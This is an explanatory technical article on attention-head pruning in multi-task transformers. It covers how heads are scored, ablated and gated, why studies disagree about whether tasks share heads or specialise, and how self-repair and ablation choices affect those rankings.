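# Attention-head pruning in multi-task transformers: how to tell which heads tasks share and which specialise

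## Attention heads, shared encoders and the meanings of "shared" and "specialised"

Attention-head pruning is a way to find out which parts of a transformer a task depends on. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between the words of a text. Researchers can switch a head off and measure how the model's accuracy changes. If one transformer is trained on several tasks, the same procedure should show which heads are used for all of them and which are used for only one.

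The two studies that most directly address whether tasks share heads seem to contradict each other. He and Choi (2021), in *The Stem Cell Hypothesis*, found that five tasks of grammatical and semantic analysis rely on nearly the same heads. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, found that heads specialise by task. The findings seem to conflict partly because "shared" can mean at least three different things when applied to a head. Distinguishing these meanings requires some knowledge of what a head computes.

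### What a head computes

Both studies work mainly with encoders. An encoder reads a whole text and returns one vector, or list of numbers, for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The standard example is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The smaller of its two versions, BERT-base, gives every token a starting vector of 768 numbers and passes these vectors through 12 layers, each with an attention part followed by a feed-forward part.

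Attention is the only place where tokens exchange information. Stack the vectors of an *n*-token text as the rows of a matrix $X$. Head $h$ has three learned matrices, which turn $X$ into queries $Q_h = XW_h^Q$, keys $K_h = XW_h^K$ and values $V_h = XW_h^V$, each with $d_k = 64$ numbers per token. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined the output of a head as

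$$A_h(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_h K_h^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V_h$$

The product $Q_h K_h^\top$ is an *n*-by-*n* table with a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, here 8, keeps the scores from getting too large, and the softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. The head's output for a token is a weighted average of all the tokens' value vectors. If a head's weights for a verb fall mostly on the verb's object, the output at the verb's position is roughly a compressed copy of the object's vector.

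Twelve heads do this side by side with different matrices. Vaswani and colleagues join the outputs end to end, 12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token, and multiply the result by an output matrix $W^O$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this equals cutting $W^O$ into one slice per head and adding up the products:

$$\mathrm{Concat}(A_1(X),\dots,A_{12}(X))\,W^O = \sum_{h=1}^{12} A_h(X)\,W_h^O$$

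The layer adds this sum to $X$ itself, so that every head contributes one term to a running representation. That is why pruning is possible at all. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a switch $\xi_h$ in front of each term. With the normalisation step that follows, the attention part becomes

$$X' = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\!\left(X + \sum_{h=1}^{12} \xi_h\, A_h(X)\,W_h^O\right)$$

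Setting $\xi_h = 0$ deletes head $h$. The sum keeps its shape, so the model still runs. It would run even with all twelve heads off, since $X$ would pass through. But it may perform worse, because training fitted the later layers to sums with every term present. If accuracy hardly changes, Michel and colleagues call the head redundant "given the rest of the model". The qualifier is needed because a second head may be supplying the same information.

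BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, and pruning heads leaves the feed-forward parts in place. These process each token separately, expanding its vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 and shrinking it back. They hold about 4.7 million weights per layer, against 2.4 million for attention. (Michel and colleagues put attention at roughly a third of all parameters. For BERT-base that holds within the layers, and the figure is nearer a quarter once one counts the table of starting vectors.)

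A head's importance also depends on what the feed-forward part does with its output. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) zeroed a layer's feed-forward output in V-JEPA, one of the four 384-head video encoders they studied. When they ranked that layer's heads again, some moved far up or down. A head's importance can therefore change when another part of the network changes.

### One encoder, several tasks

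BERT is trained in two stages. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues used about 3.3 billion words of text from books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens, hid most of these, and trained the model to predict the originals and whether one sentence follows another. In fine-tuning, a researcher adds an output layer for one task and continues training all the parameters on labelled examples. This produces a single-task model, so five tasks need five copies of a 110-million-parameter network.

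A joint model has one encoder with a separate output layer for each task. In He and Choi's version, each training step draws a batch from one task and updates the encoder and that task's output layer. The chance of drawing a task grows with its dataset size raised to the power 0.8, and rescaling the losses keeps any one task from dominating. Training on every task therefore updates the same 144 heads. Negative transfer, where joint training makes a task's results worse than training on it alone, is a separate issue from which heads the tasks use.

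He and Choi trained a joint model, but they compared tasks using single-task models. Across those models, "head 3 of layer 6" refers to five heads, one in each model, that began as the same pre-trained head and were fine-tuned on different tasks. Li and colleagues pruned heads within joint models, where the same label refers to a single set of weights.

The studies also use different tasks: He and Choi's five come from OntoNotes 5, a corpus of annotated text, while Li and colleagues took four from the GLUE benchmark (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) and added a news dataset. The examples below use the sentence "Maria sold the car in March". The label counts for the OntoNotes tasks are the ones He and Choi use when they examine single heads.

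| Task | What the model must produce | Labels | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging (POS) | A word class for each word: "sold" is a past-tense verb | 49 | 75,000 sentences |
| Named entity recognition (NER) | Spans that name something, with a type: "Maria" is a person, "March" a date | 19 | 60,000 sentences |
| Dependency parsing (DEP) | A link from each word to the word it depends on: "car" is the direct object of "sold" | 45 | 75,000 sentences |
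| Constituency parsing (CON) | A tree of nested phrases: "the car" is a noun phrase within a verb phrase | 23 | 75,000 sentences |
| Semantic role labelling (SRL) | Who did what to whom: Maria is the seller, the car the thing sold | 67 | 75,000 sentences |
| MNLI | Whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither | 3 | 393,000 pairs |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 2 | 364,000 pairs |
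| QNLI | Whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question | 2 | 105,000 pairs |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 2 | 67,000 sentences |
| AG's News | The topic of a news text | 4 | 120,000 texts |

The OntoNotes tasks need an answer for every word or phrase, and all but POS use fairly elaborate output layers. The other tasks need one label for the whole input. So the two studies might have found different patterns even if they had used identical methods.

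### Three claims in one word

Saying that two tasks share a head may mean that a pruning method, run once for each task, keeps the head both times. It may instead mean that switching the head off in the trained model lowers accuracy on both tasks. Or it may mean that the head performs the same computation in both, such as copying the same kind of information between the same kinds of words.

"Specialised" likewise has three meanings. It can mean that the method keeps the head for only one task, that removing the head harms only one task or harms it more than the others, or that the head does something only one task uses.

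An invented example shows how much these meanings can differ. A small joint model has four heads and two tasks, sentiment classification (A) and paraphrase detection (B). For each task, a researcher runs a pruning method that keeps training the model while removing heads. Separately, the researcher switches off one head at a time in the original model, without retraining.

| Head | Pruning keeps it for | Points lost on A / B when it alone is off | What it does |
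|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 8 / 6 | In A, links "not" to the word it negates; in B, links words that occur in both sentences |
| 2 | A and B | 0 / 0 | In both, copies information from the previous word |
| 3 | neither | 0 / 0 | The same as head 2 |
| 4 | A only | 5 / 3 | In A, links adjectives to nouns; in B, adds nearly the same vector whatever the text |

The tasks share heads 1 and 2 by selection, heads 1 and 4 by removal, and heads 2 and 3 by computation. Each criterion gives two shared heads out of four, but the pair is different each time.

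Heads 2 and 3 are duplicates, so removing either one does no harm, though removing both might. Pruning keeps one of them, and it happened to keep the same one for both tasks. If it had kept head 3 for B, the two selections would have shared only head 1. Head 4 matters to B because the later layers depend on a constant that it adds. The pruning run for B drops this head because training can store the constant elsewhere, whereas switching the head off without retraining removes the constant and doesn't replace it.

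In real models too, which heads are selected depends heavily on the selection rule. *CASS* (2026), a method for merging separately trained models, scores a head for each task by how far its contribution to that task exceeds its average across tasks. The top fifth of heads by this score overlap little between many pairs of tasks. The scoring rule is partly responsible, since subtracting the average discounts whatever a head contributes to all tasks alike. A ranking by raw contribution would put a head that contributes strongly to every task near the top of every list.

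Removing a selected head does not necessarily do harm, either. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) reports tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. For each pair of settings it compared, it separated the heads that ranked in the top 100 in both settings from those that did so in only one. Removing any of the 12 setting-specific groups did no detectable damage beyond that of removing random groups of the same size from the same layers. This does not show that those heads are idle, because the groups may have been too small to reveal an effect. In the three pairs where the analysis also drew equally small groups from the shared heads, removing those had no detectable effect either.

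In Yang and colleagues' video encoders, the two claims roughly agree. For V-JEPA, the top quarter of heads for recognising actions and the top quarter for recognising objects had 57 of 96 heads in common, compared with the 24 expected by chance. Removing the top quarter for actions lowered the score on that task by 34 points and the scores on three others by between 19 and 31 points.

If removing a component harms one task, the other tasks must also be tested to tell whether the component is specialised, because it may matter to all of them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed the most important components for each of six tasks from five language models. By one scoring method, removing a task's own components harmed it by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's; by a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. This is weak evidence about heads,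 because the components include whole feed-forward blocks, which make up over 90% of the selected sets in some models. Work on heads alone suggests more specialisation. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), switching off five heads badly damaged one ability, such as mathematical reasoning, and left general language ability largely intact. That analysis had first filtered out a few "universal heads" that affect several tasks.

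The hardest claim to establish is that a head performs the same computation for two tasks. Ablation (switching a head off in a trained model) can show that the head matters without showing what it does (*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, 2026). *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates that about 90% of the heads in the language model GPT-2 small have at least two functions. One of them copies digits in some texts and helps predict encoded strings at the end of web addresses in others. Two tasks could easily depend on such a head for unrelated reasons.

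The best evidence that tasks reuse heads comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They traced how GPT-2 Medium handles two tasks: working out which of two people receives something, and naming the colour of one object in a list. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were common to both tasks, and many had the same role in each, such as copying the answer into the output. Three other heads were active in both tasks but helped in only one. In the names task, they steered later heads away from the repeated, wrong name. In the colours task, they spread the same kind of signal over all the candidate colours, right and wrong, and replacing their output with their output from a different input slightly improved the model's margin for the right answer.

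Some measurements on joint models show which heads are selected for a task, while others estimate the effect of removing a head. A gate is a trainable switch on a head, and its utilisation rate is the learned probability that the head stays on for a given task. Maps of these rates are evidence about selection, as is the overlap between the heads that two tasks keep. He and Choi's main finding is of this kind. An importance score estimates how much removing a head would reduce performance, but a list of the top 30% of heads by score is again a selection.

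Li and colleagues then remove the listed heads, which tests the removal claim. Their dissociation score is positive whenever removing a task's own top heads lowers performance on that task more than removing another task's top heads does, even if both drops are severe. Heads can therefore be specialised by this score and still be shared in the sense that removing them harms both tasks, so the two studies' findings could hold together in one model.

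Probes test what information can be read from a head. They provide evidence about what the head computes, but a task may not use everything a probe can read. The share of heads each task keeps does not establish any of the three claims. Two tasks that each keep 72 of BERT-base's 144 heads might keep the same 72 or have none in common.

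## Ranking heads by what their removal costs

The most direct way to rank heads is to switch each one off in turn and record how far the model's score falls. Michel and colleagues did this with two trained models, and also proposed a gradient score as a shortcut, which is still in use. One model was BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI. The other was an English-to-French translation model, with a six-layer encoder that reads the English sentence and a six-layer decoder that writes the French one. Each encoder layer has one set of self-attention heads. Each decoder layer has two sets: decoder self-attention, which draws on the French written so far, and encoder-decoder attention, which draws on the encoder's output. Each set has 16 heads, so the model has 96 heads of each of the three kinds.

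### One head at a time

Michel and colleagues switched off a translation model's 96 encoder heads one at a time. The full model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. Only eight removals changed the score significantly at the 1% level, where about one in 96 would pass by chance, and four of those eight improved it. The largest drop was 0.53 points. Removing a single head from BERT also usually made little difference.

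They then removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. In BERT, this never lowered accuracy by more than 0.96 points, and none of the changes was significant. The other 11 layers kept all their heads each time, so the result does not show that BERT can run with one head in each of its 12 layers. Most layers of the translation model could also be reduced to one head with little loss, but reducing the last encoder-decoder layer lowered BLEU by 13.56. When they chose the remaining head on one test set and measured the effect on another, reducing that layer lowered BLEU by 18.89, and only half of the model's layers could be reduced without a significant change.

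To test removing many heads at once, Michel and colleagues sorted all the heads by importance and removed them in steps of 10%. The translation score held until about 20% of heads were gone and BERT's accuracy until about 40%, after which both fell sharply. BERT could lose more heads on some other tasks, up to 60% on SST-2 and 50% on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and MRPC (spotting paraphrases). A 2026 review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, says the same study removed 70–90% of BERT's heads with minimal loss, which is well above any figure in the original study.

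Michel and colleagues checked whether the same heads matter on other data by repeating the single removals on a second test set for each model. They used a version of MNLI drawn from other kinds of text for one model and a collection of noisy text for the translation model. For both models, the effects of removing each head correlated above 0.5 between the two test sets, and they called the most important heads "universally" important. But only the texts differed between a model's two test sets; the weights, output layer and task were the same. A head that links words in the premise to words in the hypothesis could matter for every kind of MNLI text and be useless for judging film reviews. The correlation is therefore evidence that importance carries over between domains, but not between tasks.

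Differences in importance between heads also emerge during training. In a smaller German-English model, after one or two passes through the data, the damage from pruning grew in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that all of them mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, up to 40% of heads could be removed while the model kept 85–90% of its score. Rankings of two models may therefore differ simply because one was trained for much longer.

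### A score from the gradient

Measuring 144 heads takes 144 runs over the test data, or 720 for a joint model with five tasks. Michel and colleagues' shortcut needs only one forward and one backward pass over the data for each task. (Voita and colleagues, working at the same time, trained the switches instead.)

Treat the switch $\xi_h$ as a dial that can take any value from 0 to 1, and write $C_h = A_h(X)W_h^O$ for the head's contribution to its layer, so that the layer adds $\xi_h C_h$. Removing the head turns the dial from 1 to 0. If the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes in a roughly straight line along the way, its slope at 1 is enough to predict the result:

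$$\mathcal{L}(\xi_h{=}0)-\mathcal{L}(\xi_h{=}1)\;\approx\;-\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right|_{\xi_h=1}$$

Turning the dial scales $C_h$ up or down, so by the chain rule the slope is the inner product of $C_h$ with the gradient of the loss at that point. The importance score is the average size of this slope over texts $x$:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\left\langle C_h,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial C_h}\right\rangle\right|$$

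A head gets a high score if it adds a large vector in a direction that affects the loss, but a score near zero if later layers don't use that direction, however large the vector is.

Michel and colleagues found it "crucial" to take the absolute value of each slope before averaging. Suppose a head's slope is +0.4 on one text and −0.4 on another. Removing the head would lower the loss on the first text by about 0.4 and raise it on the second by about 0.4. The slopes average to 0, the same as for a head that does nothing, but their absolute values average to 0.4.

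However, the score ignores the sign of the slope. A head with a slope of +0.4 on both texts also scores 0.4, although removing it would improve the model. The score estimates how strongly a head affects the loss, which can be much larger than the net harm of removing it. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) showed in *Entropy Meets Importance* that the sum of the removed heads' scores is an upper limit on the first-order part of the increase in loss. Even so, Michel and colleagues got better results by pruning in order of $I_h$ than in order of the measured harm from removing each head alone. This may be because the measured harm is an average over a test set, in which opposite effects cancel.

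The last step is to normalise by layer, dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. For example, if two heads in one layer have raw scores of 0.3 and 0.4, and the two in another have 0.03 and 0.04, the divisors are 0.5 and 0.05, and the normalised scores are 0.6 and 0.8 in both layers. This removes the tenfold difference between the layers, so a normalised score shows only how a head ranks within its own layer.

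Dividing the scores in each layer by their l2 norm affects which layers lose heads first. In a layer of 12 equally important heads, each gets 0.29, whatever the raw scores were. In a layer with one dominant head, that head gets nearly 1 and the other 11 get nearly 0, so pruning from a single ranking of all heads removes most of that layer's heads early. Raw scores are needed to show that one task relies on lower layers and another on upper ones.

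Choi and colleagues retested the gradient score on BERT-base. The table gives the average result over eight GLUE tasks, on which the full model scored 86.80.

| Heads pruned | At random | By gradient score | By gradient score and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.42 | 86.50 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 84.47 | 85.20 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 79.50 | 81.43 |

Pruning by gradient score is clearly better than chance, but performance starts to drop with fewer heads removed than in the original experiments. Accuracy fell from 84.57 to 82.25 on MNLI with 30% of heads removed, and from 92.43 to 87.27 on SST-2 with 50% removed. On CoLA, pruning by this score removed heads from the lower layers first, perhaps partly because the formula Choi and colleagues give for it does not normalise by layer.

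Their remedy adds attention entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention over the tokens. Two heads with very different attention patterns can have similar gradient scores, and the combined score ranks the one that concentrates on a few tokens higher. They tune entropy's weight separately for each task and pruning level. This suits compression but makes tasks harder to compare, since two tasks' lists could differ only because their scores use different weights.

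In large language models, the upper layers may be the better place to cut. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, removed the query and key matrices from the top eight layers of LLaMA3.1-8B, so that each token there passes on only its own value vector, scaled by a tuned factor. The model still solved 36% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 50% before pruning. With four other methods that also pruned a quarter of the heads, it solved 3% or less. The methods differ in what they keep as well as where they cut, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layer position. It does show that pruning by a standard score can do much more damage than another cut of the same size.

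The gradient score can also fail when the straight line is a poor fit. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the signed version of the same approximation. Let $M$ be some measure of the model's output and $\delta$ the change made to a head's output (for removal, $\delta=-C_h$). Adding the next term of the Taylor series gives

$$\Delta M\approx \nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

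where $H$ contains the second derivatives. Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, had described one such source. When a softmax is saturated, with nearly all its weight on one token, its slope is close to zero, and a large change in its input can have an effect that the slope does not predict.

One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by the measured effect of changing its output but only 27th by the gradient estimate, which was too low by a factor of 4.4. Adding the second-order term moved it up to 12th. For the five most important components in that task, this correction cut the average error from 18% to 12% of the range of true effects, and splitting the correction into five smaller steps cut it to 3%. However, in Pythia-410M a single correction raised the error on the same task from 22% to 47%, and in several tests of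 factual recall the error stayed above 40% even with five steps. When an argument depends on a short list of heads, it is still safer to measure the effect of removing them.

### Duplicate heads and compensation

Measured removals can mislead as well, as with the duplicate heads 2 and 3 in the previous section's invented example. Suppose the later layers need only one copy of what these heads supply. With $s=\xi_2+\xi_3$ for the number of copies present, let the loss be

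$$\mathcal{L}=0.2+1.3\,\max(0,\,1-s)$$

With one or both heads on, the loss is 0.2, and with both off it is 1.5. The loss is flat around $s=2$, so both slopes are zero and the gradient score, like single removals, fails to show that the pair matters. A researcher who ranks the heads once and prunes from the bottom of the list will remove both. Ranking again after the first removal avoids this, because removing the remaining head would then raise the loss by 1.3.

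The example depends on the later layers needing only one copy. If they responded to the total across copies, each removal would do some harm. Testing every pair of heads would reveal such duplicates, but BERT-base has 10,296 pairs, and the test would still miss cases where three heads hold the same copy, because removing any two leaves the third.

One well-studied task is choosing the next name in "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". In GPT-2 small, three heads do much of the copying of "Mary" to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, and the model's margin for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, already known as backups, roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding these eight at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so they had compensated for part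 of the removal.

Gong and colleagues also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless head to any score based on the intact model's activations, gradients and single removals. Their alternative compares a head's removal effect before and after a chosen set $\mathcal{S}$ is gone:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(\mathcal{S})=\mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|\mathcal{S}})-\mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

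Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the output when head $u$ is removed from the intact model, $\delta z_{u|\mathcal{S}}$ is the change when $\mathcal{S}$ is already missing, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single removal and 65% for a gradient score (chance is 50%). However, the researcher must first know which heads are primary. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the 94% to about 40%. In a wider test on 12 sets of heads, the score's rank correlation with measured compensation was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12.

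Self-repair is the tendency of later parts of a network to make up for a removed part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. A component's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the predicted word if everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how much that score drops when the component is removed and the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because a removal can also disrupt later layers.

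The reason was that other layers compensated. Removing the attention part of layer 18, for example, made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the favoured word, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where this effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. The model compensated even though it had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts of a network at random. An earlier hypothesis was that dropout caused compensation by teaching networks to cope with damage.

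McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same self-repair when they removed single heads, on ordinary text and across several families of models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied widely between heads, and for the same head from one word to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may explain why Michel and colleagues could remove single heads with so little loss in performance.

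Part of the effect comes from the way the model scales its running representation, which it divides by a measure of the representation's size before the output. Removing a head usually makes the representation smaller, so the division shrinks it less and the remaining components have more influence on the output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, and call the figure indicative.

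The rest may not need a special repair mechanism either. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Remove the head and the neuron has nothing to respond to, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They varied the signal in a component gradually, with $\lambda=1$ for its normal value, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal that belongs to the opposite answer. The contribution of a later unit $r$ then followed a straight line:

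$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The line would bend if a backup switched on only when the signal failed. In four language models judging statements true or false, 68 of 81 later units followed the line, and 52 of these had a negative slope, meaning they offset the signal even in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues had selected the units for their link to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since the backups they measured already contributed 0.57 before anything was removed.

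A head may contribute equally to two tasks but look important for only one, because later layers compensate for its removal in the other. These experiments all used models that predict the next word, so they do not show how much a fine-tuned BERT compensates.

### What takes the head's place

Switching a head off means replacing its output with another value, such as zero. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of harm this can do. The replacement deletes what the head had computed about the text. It may also mislead the later layers by giving them a value that belongs to a different text, or one they never received in training, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Only the harm from deletion reflects the head's importance. The common replacements differ in how much spoofing they add.

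| Replacement | What the later layers receive | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Zero is a neutral value, and any constant the head supplies is part of what it does |
| Mean | The head's average output over a set of texts | Only what varies between those texts matters, and the average is a value the later layers can handle |
| Resampled | The head's output on another text, drawn at random | The other text's information does no harm of its own, and enough draws will average out the noise |
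| Optimised | The constant that does the least damage, found by training | The least harmful constant is the best stand-in for having no information |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, point out that mean and resampled replacements delete only the part of a head's output that varies across the reference texts and preserve the constant part. The choice between zeroing and replacement can therefore decide whether a head counts as shared. In the same invented example, zeroing head 4 lowers task B's score by 3 points because it removes a constant vector. Setting the head's output to its mean on task B keeps that vector and hardly lowers the score. Head 4 therefore counts as shared under zeroing but as specialised for task A under mean replacement.

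Li and Janson's optimised constant gives the smallest loss increase of any replacement that ignores the text. A random value drawn independently of the text gives an average of the increases from many constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. Any increase above this minimum from another such method is therefore spoofing. In GPT-2 small's name task, the median component's loss increase with the optimised constant was 11% of the increase with zeroing, 18% of that with resampling and 33% of that with mean replacement, so most of the increase measured by zeroing came from the zeros themselves.

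The ranking changed too. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which leaves most of the text's information in place. The optimised ranking had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this reference, the mean and resampled rankings 0.83, and the zero ranking 0.59. (These figures cover feed-forward blocks as well as heads.)

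Zero still has the advantage of being the value a deleted head leaves behind. Zeroing a head therefore tests directly whether a task survives pruning without retraining, including any effects of spoofing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies heads that emerge when language models are trained to reason, uses zero for this reason, and because the mean replacements it tried hardly distinguished one group of heads from another. But *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing was too aggressive, and that the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero because it disturbs the size of the running representation most.

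Comparing tasks is harder when a head's output is replaced with a mean or an optimised constant, because that value is usually computed on the task's own texts. The same head then gets one replacement for sentiment and another for paraphrases, which may account for part of any difference in the effect of removing it. Using one set of reference texts for all tasks would give each head the same replacement throughout. Zero is also the same vector for every task, but Ahmad and colleagues found that its position on their scale from normal to reversed signal varied from prompt to prompt, so even identical replacements can differ in strength as interventions.

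### Checking a ranking

Recent work still uses the 2019 score in simple ways. *Pruning for Performance* (2025), which classifies idioms and metaphors in Konkani with a multilingual BERT, removed only heads that scored exactly zero and kept 132 of 144 for both tasks. The score is an average of absolute values, so it is zero only if the value is zero for every text. This cutoff therefore finds idle heads but does not rank the rest.

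A ranking's reliability depends partly on details that papers seldom report. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found code that was meant to switch off one head but instead zeroed a 64-number slice of the attention layer's final output, after the output matrix had mixed all twelve heads into every number. The code should have zeroed the head's slice before that matrix. When GPT-2 small had to continue a repeated list of words, the faulty and correct versions gave almost unrelated results for the 144 heads (a correlation of 0.06), and their top fives had no head in common.

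Huang then used the correct version to test what conclusions a ranking can support. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer. The top five heads were chosen on half of the examples and tested on the other half. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for heads drawn at random and 0.05 for other heads from the same layers. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly identical in the two halves.

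The top heads therefore had a real and repeatable effect on copying. To test whether they were specific to copying, Huang removed the same heads while the model did arithmetic. The effect on copying was larger by 0.14, a gap that random sets of heads matched or exceeded about 8% of the time. In a larger run planned in advance, the gap shrank to 0.06, and random sets matched it 27% of the time. In DistilGPT2, which has half as many layers, the same comparison did favour specialisation, and almost no random set produced as large a gap.

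## Learning which heads to drop

A researcher can train gates that switch heads on or off instead of ranking the heads of a finished model. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) put a trainable gate on each head and added a penalty for every open gate. Training then found a small set of heads that could still do the task. He and Choi used the same type of gate to compare their five tasks, so their result depends on what such a gate measures.

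### From a count to a gradient

The gate $g_h$ is a trainable version of the previous section's switch $\xi_h$, with the same value for every text. Ideally, training would minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta,g)+\lambda\sum_h \mathbb{1}[g_h\neq 0]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the sum counts the open gates (the $L_0$ norm) and $\lambda$ is the price of a head. With $\lambda=0.02$, a head is worth keeping only if the task loss would rise by more than 0.02 without it.

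This objective handles duplicate heads better than a single ranking does. In the previous section's example, the loss was 0.2 with one or both of two duplicate heads on and 1.5 with both off. With a penalty of 0.1 for each head left on, the total is 0.4 with both on, 0.3 with one and 1.5 with none. Minimising the total removes one head and keeps the other, but the objective doesn't determine which.

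Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of nonzero gates, because that count has no useful gradient. Shrinking a gate from 1 towards 0 leaves the count unchanged until the gate reaches exactly 0, when the count drops by 1. Trying every combination is impossible, since 144 heads allow about $2\times10^{43}$ masks. A penalty on the size of the gates would have a useful gradient, but if the weights are training too, training can halve a gate and double the matching slice of $W^O$, which lowers the penalty without removing any heads.

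Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, solved this problem for weights and neurons by making the gates random. If head $h$ is open with probability $\pi_h$, the expected number of open gates is $\sum_h\pi_h$, which is easy to differentiate. The task loss is harder to differentiate, because each sampled gate is 0 or 1 and a tiny change in $\pi_h$ usually leaves the sample unchanged. They needed a gate that changes smoothly with its parameter but is still exactly 0 in some draws. Their Hard Concrete distribution produces such a gate in four steps.

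1. Draw a random number $u_h$ evenly from between 0 and 1.
2. Combine it with the gate's trainable parameter $a_h$ and squash the result into the same range, using $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$:

$$s_h=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{u_h}{1-u_h}+a_h}{\beta}\right)$$

3. Stretch this to a slightly wider interval, from $\gamma<0$ to $\zeta>1$: $\;\bar s_h=s_h(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma$.
4. Clip whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1: $\;g_h=\min(1,\max(0,\bar s_h))$.

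The temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the draws cluster at the two ends. Louizos and colleagues set it to 2/3, with stretch limits of −0.1 and 1.1.

All the randomness comes from $u_h$, which doesn't depend on $a_h$. Once $u_h$ is fixed, the gate is a deterministic function of $a_h$, and the gradient of the task loss can pass through it. When step 4 clips the value, the slope is zero for that draw, so the gradient has to come from other draws. The stretching makes exact zeros possible, because without it $s_h$ would approach 0 but never reach it.

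The expected count now has a formula. A gate is open when $\bar s_h>0$, which means $s_h>-\gamma/(\zeta-\gamma)$. Undoing step 2 turns this into a condition on $\log\frac{u_h}{1-u_h}$, a quantity that falls below any value $x$ with probability $\sigma(x)$. The result is

$$P(g_h\neq0)=\sigma\!\left(a_h-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

and the training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta,g)\big]+\lambda\sum_h P(g_h\neq 0)$$

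Voita and colleagues draw new gate values for every batch and update the gate parameters along with the weights.

### What a utilisation rate measures

He and Choi use $\sigma(a_h-\log(-\gamma/\zeta))$ as a head's utilisation rate and call it the expected value of the gate. It is the formula above with $\beta=1$, so it gives the probability that the gate is nonzero rather than the gate's expected value.

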